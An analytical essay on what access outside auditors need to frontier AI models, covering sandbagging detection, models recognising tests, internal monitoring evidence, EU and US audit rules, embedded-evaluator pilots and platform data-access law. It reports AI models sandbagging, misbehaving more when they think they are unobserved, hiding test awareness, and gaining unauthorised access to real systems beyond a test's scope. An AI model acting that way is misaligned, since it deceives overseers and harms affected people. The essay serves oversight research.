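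Queries alone sometimes caught sandbagging. In phase one, better prompts raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by eight percentage points, or about six of the 78 challenges, and the searching team correctly flagged it as sandbagging. Sandbagging may also be easier to catch when a model hasn't been directly trained to do it. When o3 failed a chemistry test on purpose, it wrote down its plan, whereas Cedar and Oak could sandbag without reasoning about it. The two games involved only one searching team and ten models, which is too few to estimate a reliable success rate for any kind of access.

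### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, argues that this ability makes black-box tests unreliable for detecting deception and other behaviour that could lead to people losing control of AI systems. A deceptive model that recognises tests could pass them all and then misbehave in real use.

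The best evidence that o3's stated belief about being tested affected its behaviour comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited its reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert misconduct rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

This experiment supports better query features more than white-box access. The testers needed to see the full reasoning and replace parts of it, which is a form of prefilling, but they did not need to see the weights or internal activity. Apollo is right that ordinary commercial access doesn't allow this, but a provider could give approved auditors an endpoint that does.

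Apollo's case for white-box access is stronger when a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. A different technique, which translates internal activity into text, found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time. These rates depend on the tool, and nobody has an independent record of what the model had recognised. As the double negatives showed, such a tool can also respond to something other than what it is meant to detect.

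Even if a model only rarely recognises a test without saying so, this can limit what an auditor can rule out. Suppose the auditor sees no misconduct in 1,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 0.3%. Suppose also that the model silently recognised the test in 6.5% of those runs. In the worst case, it would otherwise have misbehaved in every run where it recognised the test, so the rate in real use could be as high as about 6.8%, and more runs would never bring this limit below 6.5%. If the model was no more inclined to misbehave in those runs than in the others, the limit would rise only from 0.30% to 0.32%. The auditor can't tell from the text alone which case applies.

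Testers can use steering to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test, then see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misconduct. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same ability whenever a company's own testers use it. This is reasonable, because an outsider without it would be checking the company's conclusion with a weaker test. The auditor would still have to show that steering suppressed only the model's awareness of being tested, because it could also disrupt other behaviour.

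Apollo goes too far in saying that evaluators must assume a model's awareness of being tested materially affects every black-box evaluation. A plain question about painkillers, for example, gives a model little reason to suspect a test. For longer tasks, auditors can use records of real conversations, or run the same task with and without an obvious sign of a test. Different results show that the sign matters, but similar results are inconclusive because the model may be ignoring the sign or may have recognised the test both times.

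Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so an auditor can't assume test results always understate the danger.

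Outside testers can still find serious misconduct by running a model and watching what it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber requests were off. A customer sending the same task to the public model might have seen only a refusal.

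### Evidence that only the provider holds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, is unlikely. It supports this conclusion with several claims that need different evidence. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which an outsider can partly test with queries. Another is that the training was unlikely to produce severe, undetected misalignment, which an auditor can't check without knowledge of the training. A third is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from models it uses internally. To check that, an auditor has to know what the company's monitoring catches and misses.

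Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for the evaluation institute METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

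The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which auditors can investigate with queries, although sandbagging could mislead them. But examples that appeared only in Anthropic's internal version of the report led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No query to Claude would have returned those examples, so an outsider with every log probability and the full reasoning could still have judged the safeguards too favourably.

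The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on the company's choice of examples. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Relying on a company's selection of transcripts is risky even if the company is honest. Anthropic found the first three of its four hacking incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious. An auditor querying the released Opus 4.6 could have learned whether it was capable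 of such an intrusion, but not that one had already happened.

Some questions concern the company more than any model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. An outsider can measure the improvement in released models, but needs internal data to work out how much AI contributed to it. After seeing such data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in assessing the acceleration, so readers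 can't fully check its reasoning.

The table sorts audit questions by the least access needed to get a useful answer. An auditor may still want more access to save money or to check a result in another way.

| Access needed | Audit question | What the auditor uses |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | How often does a fairly common behaviour occur? | Repeated queries with users' settings |
| Text answers | Does changing an applicant's name change the decision? | Matched pairs of applications |
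| Text answers | Can people get round the model's refusals in known ways? | Known attacks, including those developed on open-weight models |
| Better query features | How likely is one exact text that the model almost never writes? | Scoring |
| Better query features | Has a small change been made to the model? | Log probabilities, or a temperature near 0 |
| Better query features | Did the model or a filter refuse? | Refusal codes and the serving model's name |
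| Better query features | Does the model behave differently after writing that it is in a test? | Full reasoning that the auditor can edit |
| More than queries | Is the model hiding an ability it won't show when prompted? | Further training on correct answers |
| More than queries | Does the model recognise tests without writing so? | Internal activity and steering |
| More than queries | Does the model have a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | Weights and training data, with no guarantee of finding it |
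| More than queries | What have models done inside the company, and did its monitoring notice? | Transcripts, alerts and incident records |

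## What access do AI laws and audit agreements grant?

Several laws now require frontier AI companies to accept outside scrutiny, and in the autumn of 2026 some companies promised more than the law requires. Most of these laws and agreements specify which companies are covered and what they must publish, but give much less detail about what an auditor may send to a model and what the auditor must receive back. The European Union's texts are the most detailed on this access.

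### The EU's power to request an interface

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents don't show whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so the provider does not choose its own auditor.

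A request has to state its purpose and set a deadline. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2026.

Article 92 mentions API access but doesn't specify which features the API must offer. If the Commission asked only for API access to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic could arguably comply with its ordinary API, which returns no log probabilities, rejects prefilled answers and gives only a summary of the reasoning. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover all three missing features and an endpoint without filters, but the Commission would have to know to ask for them.

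It would also have to ask for enough queries. Suppose a provider allows 1,000 answers an hour. In four weeks of continuous testing, the Commission's experts could collect about 670,000 answers, too few to measure the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers to within 20%. Checking each of 313 questions for such a behaviour would take 13 months.

Article 92 leaves the details, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing rules. Those rules would be a natural place to list access features. The article gives no rights to university researchers or journalists acting on their own, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, which provides an access route for researchers who study online platforms.

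### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on access.

That chapter comes closest of these texts to listing query features. Under its Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its logits or other raw outputs, its reasoning, its internal activity and gradients, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also receive information such as the system prompt. The appendix doesn't mention seeds, temperature, logit bias, prefilling or scoring, although an evaluator could argue that "adequate access" includes them.

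Under a separate measure on testing after release, companies should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If companies follow the measure, these evaluators can read reasoning that paying customers can't. Companies also should not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections resemble the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

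The Code also affects access indirectly. Apollo Research points out that it requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, further training exposed deliberate underperformance better than prompts did, so a company that takes the requirement seriously may have to give evaluators more than query access.

Time is the only resource the Code quantifies. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes it as calling at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Too little time can make other access useless. For example, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments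 to take a significant amount of time to develop.

These rules have large gaps. Companies select the evaluators, though they must publish their criteria for choosing those who test after release. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code sets no penalty for turning an evaluator away, so the Commission could penalize a company for doing so only by showing that the company had broken the Act itself.

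### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an independent audit. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much they were involved before a release. A developer that gave outsiders only a week with its public API could comply by disclosing that. These laws can still help auditors, because a published framework contains promises that someone can check.

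Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also sets requirements for accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results. The coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, mentions no interface features that a developer must provide. It compares the auditors to accounting firms and expects them to need access to a developer's internal systems to check compliance. Such an auditor might read records and interview staff without querying a model. That could be enough to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether those tests would have detected a problem.

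SB 315 requires the developer to arrange the audit, and the developer presumably also picks the auditor. Other states are trying to control who is eligible to audit. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, in the coalition's words, bars "any unregistered person or company" from offering or conducting an AI audit. That could affect journalists and academics, depending on what counts as an audit. A companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license them. The California working groups could specify minimum access for auditors as well as qualifications, but are not required to.

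### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to set up safety controls, monitor them internally, have outsiders assess them and let an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up these terms as "police yourselves". The Accord is voluntary, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it could lead to federal legislation.

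The companies choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. An evaluator who helped design a company's controls could apparently also assess them.

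*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not yet sent any queries, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. An auditor hired in December may also have no final standards to test against until the end of January.

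Newsday reported that an executive order in June created a separate framework for the federal government to vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The administration didn't publish the framework, and in September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. As long as it stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether government testers get more than ordinary API access.

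### Evaluators inside the companies

Company executives made the boldest promises of access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" the same day. The promises followed a public outcry over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

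The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR, replied with conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and spaces as internal assessors, access to the company's board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities.

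This kind of condition avoids the need to list features. If a company's own safety team can get log probabilities, turn off filters and edit a model's reasoning, an outside evaluator with equal access can too, and the right still applies when the tools change. But an outsider may not know which tools the internal team has, so can't easily tell if something is missing.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published a few days after the letter, turns the idea into design choices about scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends starting with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it limits what they can do, and whether its models are aligned. It says assessments should be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising disputes. It also argues that working inside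 the company allows stronger security controls, which partly addresses providers' concerns about releasing sensitive features through an API.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo says auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's employees will find it hard to criticise them.

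Evaluators who work inside an AI company might also get different answers from its models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in August that frontier models adapt their responses to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. If an embedded evaluator's queries look like an employee's, the results could be slightly too favourable. Evaluators could check this by sending some of the same questions from an ordinary customer account.

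### What OpenAI's assessors received

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The public descriptions show roughly what each organisation could examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Access described in public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring systems |
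| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | Answers sampled from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their full reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Training runs | Internal activity of models |

This is much more than OpenAI's customers get. Even before the pilots, OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints, as it did for GPT-5. The new agreements add access to training data and monitoring records, and the right to question researchers, which together meet several needs that queries can't.

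Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. For six weeks starting in early December, Transluce's staff have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and run some of their own tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and pays for computing, but not for the work. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will report the refusal publicly.

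Transluce announced special access to only one query feature, raw reasoning. It hasn't announced a right to see log probabilities, prefill responses or edit reasoning, though it may be able to do some of these in practice, since OpenAI's internal tools could well include them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects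 to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four assessors but says Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A reader would want to know this, though it doesn't make Goodfire's findings wrong.

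### Who controls the report

An auditor with all the access they need may still be unable to share their findings. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

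Those sources said the companies worried that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that, in response, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

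The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen how a company trains its models knows things that competitors would pay for. But, as another of Reuters' sources said, what a company considers its crucial secrets can overlap with the evidence about a model's risks. For example, a passage of hidden reasoning may be the best proof that a model planned to deceive someone. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once also has drawbacks, because few organisations can do this work and comparisons between companies would be harder.

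Under the agreements that OpenAI signed in November, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Foundation's safety committee would receive the unredacted findings.

Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can redact the confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays if there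 is a time limit.

Apollo and Transluce are allowed to say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. This lets readers tell whether an auditor found no problem or could not look. But it doesn't replace the missing evidence, and outsiders can't judge whether a redaction was justified.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

The agreement did not fix how much access Apollo would get, and within three weeks the two sides were publicly disagreeing about it. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks were continuing. Faisal (2026) reports both statements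 in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

Apollo's plan provides a way to judge what is at stake. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people would spend four months inside OpenAI examining four questions. These correspond to the four claims that, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make with confidence:

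- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it when used inside the company.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Access to one part of one model's training could help Apollo assess the first claim, but another stage of training might still have rewarded subversion. It would reveal little about the third claim, which depends on records of internal use. To assess the second and fourth, Apollo would need to run tests on the finished model and read its reasoning. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could not assess what it set out to assess.

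OpenAI's public wording could support either account. It said Apollo would work in two stages and promised, for the first, access to "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. Chen's reference to "initial access" may mean that more would follow. But the announcement referred to "models" in the plural even for the first stage, which is hard to reconcile with access to a single part of one model's training. Words such as "selected" and "relevant" also let OpenAI decide afterwards how much it had promised.

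Nightingale's researchers concluded that the access offered was insufficient to assess the claims and fell short of what OpenAI had announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Talks were continuing in early December, so OpenAI may still widen the scope. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents these pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. If so, the Accord does not help Apollo get more access, because it does not specify how much an assessor must be allowed to see.

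### A duty to be audited without a list of features

| Law or agreement | Who chooses the auditor | Access it specifies | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | APIs, other technical means, source code | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Logits, reasoning, system prompt and a version with few safeguards, as appropriate | No penalty in the Code; the Commission can enforce the Act |
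| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the company | No query features in the coalition's summary | Having no audit would breach state law |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None | Does not arise |
| White House Accord | The company | None, by Desai's and Stan's accounts | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | OpenAI | A few models, raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | Transluce can complain to the board committee and tell the public |

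Only the Code of Practice comes close to naming the features that determine what an auditor can measure, and it qualifies them with "as appropriate". Under the other laws and agreements, a company could hire a competent auditor, provide the same API that its customers use, and truthfully say it had been independently audited, even though the auditor might be unable to confirm which model was answering or to measure a rare behaviour at a reasonable cost.

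Lawmakers have a good reason not to write such features into statutes, which are harder to revise than technical standards and contracts. A law written in 2023 might have guaranteed a seed parameter, which never worked reliably, and omitted access to reasoning, which few people then thought of as a separate feature.

A contract could instead state the question and the access needed to answer it. For Apollo's fourth claim, that access would be the full reasoning, the monitor's verdicts on it, and enough queries to estimate how often the monitor fails. OpenAI could still refuse to grant it, but both sides would know before the work began that Apollo could not assess that claim.

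## What do data-access rules for online platforms teach?

Social media researchers depended for years on access that companies gave voluntarily, much as most AI auditors do now, and the companies withdrew much of it. The European Union then legally required the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access. In August 2026 it extended that requirement to ChatGPT, which has until January 2027 to comply.

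### How voluntary access shrank

In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook said the project broke its rules on automated collection and endangered privacy, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency's head of consumer protection replied that the settlement didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

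Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, says both changes came as demand for independent evidence was growing.

In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters about the effects of losing access. They reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Researchers who had lost access had more reason to respond, so the survey can't show what share of all research on X stopped.

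### Two routes to the data

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health. Article 40 lets outside researchers get data to study the same risks.

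Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what their research needs. Most research requires a way to collect posts in bulk, because copying a million of them by hand is impractical.

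Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision on access. That country is often Ireland, whose coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher survey report* (2025). If the coordinator approves the application, the applicants become vetted researchers for that project, and the coordinator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.

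The details are in a delegated act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which came into force in late October 2025. An application has to include:

- proof that each applicant belongs to a research organisation, with declarations that they are independent of relevant commercial interests and will publish their results free of charge
- the project's funding
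- a description of the data, and reasons why the research needs them
- the risks to privacy, security and confidentiality, and the measures that will reduce them
- a description of the planned research

Researchers have to describe data they have never seen when they apply for access, so each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data that are not in it. The delegated act gives examples of data they can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, changelogs of moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users.

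The company then has 15 days to request changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative that would still serve the research. Commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify a more secure way of providing the data.

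One way to give researchers access is through a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse data without taking them away. Its operator has to give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project. The company can't forbid standard analytical tools or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request allows this.

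A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision on its objections can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. Either side can still go to court.

### What researchers got under the public-data rule

X's early handling of requests shows that a legal right can deliver little at first. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, €40 million of it over researcher access. It was the first fine under the Act. A committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted version of the decision in January 2026, and Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe its contents in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both work for organisations that campaign for or monitor researcher access, but most of the details come from the Commission's findings.

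For five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. It later assigned three employees to the task, all part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but required applicants to answer its questions within two weeks. It also steered rejected applicants towards its paid API, where equivalent access cost at least $5,000 a month.

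The Commission rejected most of X's reasons for denying researchers access. Under its reading of Article 40(12), a company can't charge prohibitive prices for public data, insist that researchers belong to an institution, or exclude those outside the EU. It also can't require projects to study only Europe. For example, a researcher could collect posts about elections around the world if the comparison helped explain risks to elections in the EU.

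The Commission also ruled that X's terms of service can't bar eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public data with their own software). Researchers don't need X's permission, though X may block them until they show that they qualify. Scraping gives them an alternative when a company's official channel is slow or its data are poor.

X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up a plan for fixing these problems. *Beyond Disinformation*, a March 2026 paper, reports that X gave researchers free access only in cases covered by the Act, and everyone else had to pay.

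In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. It suspected that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, 2025, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). Both companies disputed this (Tar, 2025, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*). The online marketplace AliExpress instead offered commitments, which the Commission accepted.

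Even approved researchers may not get the same data that users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that platforms still decide which formats, types of account and historical records to include. A right of access is worth much less if researchers can't compare the data they receive with what users see. The same is true for AI auditors who can't compare the endpoint they test with the one ordinary users get.

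Researchers have also gone to court to get data. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International data about Germany's election, and X challenged the order. It is still unclear how far others can rely on this approach. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a summary updated in October, says the case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act themselves.

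### What vetted researchers got

There is no sign that anyone had received non-public data under Article 40(4) by mid-September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, told a conference on 16 September that none had been approved, according to Bruns's notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

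AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, was among the first applicants. In October 2025 it requested data on how Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, affect traffic to other websites. According to some later accounts, AlgorithmWatch already has this access, but that conflicts with Weller's account.

Coordinators normally have 80 working days to decide on an application, so one filed in the first days of the new system should have had an answer by about the end of February 2026, unless the coordinator extended the deadline. Some delay was predictable, since nobody had done this before and each application goes through several rounds of questions. A researcher comparing several platforms must also apply separately for each.

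The catalogues, which Weller called underdeveloped and highly superficial, have not yet solved the problem of describing unseen data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) argues that the duty to show necessity could make matters worse, because researchers may not know enough about a company's data to specify what they need. It proposes a minimum list of data that every platform must make available. AI auditors would benefit from a similar list of query features, since they can't ask for a setting they don't know exists.

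### Britain and the United States

Britain took a more flexible approach with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers write regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Researchers get no access under this power until ministers use it, and in September 2026 Boutopoulou was still arguing for better access. One advantage of waiting is that ministers can learn from the EU's delays before they decide who approves requests and how quickly.

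In the US, several senators have proposed a Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first introduced in 2021. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review research proposals, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce companies' duties to provide data. The bill would also protect researchers from lawsuits when they responsibly collect certain data themselves. It has stalled in Congress, so American researchers still depend largely on what companies offer. Many US-based researchers may get further by using the EU's rules, which don't require applicants to live in Europe.

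### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act and gave it four months to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). No AI chatbot had received this status before, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Peers's October summary lists no later designations.

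Article 40 already covered some AI features because they belong to a designated service. AI Overviews, for instance, are part of Google Search, and Grok's replies on X are public posts that eligible researchers can request or scrape. Claude is not part of a designated service, so Article 40 gives nobody a right to data about it.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no search, but OpenAI also has to assess the risks of "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one. The model that writes the search answers seems an even clearer case, since search can't work without it.

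OpenAI's API is a separate product from ChatGPT, and customers don't use it to search the web the way ChatGPT's users do. But most of the settings an auditor wants are in the API, so a researcher who requested log probabilities would have to argue that they were studying the model as part of ChatGPT search.

Article 40(12) could let AI auditors test what ChatGPT users actually get. OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction of ChatGPT's output, but if the Commission applied its ruling on scraping to a chatbot, eligible researchers could send ChatGPT thousands of realistic questions and save the answers. They would still receive only text.

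OpenAI could object that a new answer isn't "publicly accessible data", because it doesn't exist until someone asks the question. But Google also generates search results on request, and it would be odd if a rule written partly for search engines didn't cover their results. The Commission hasn't had to decide this yet.

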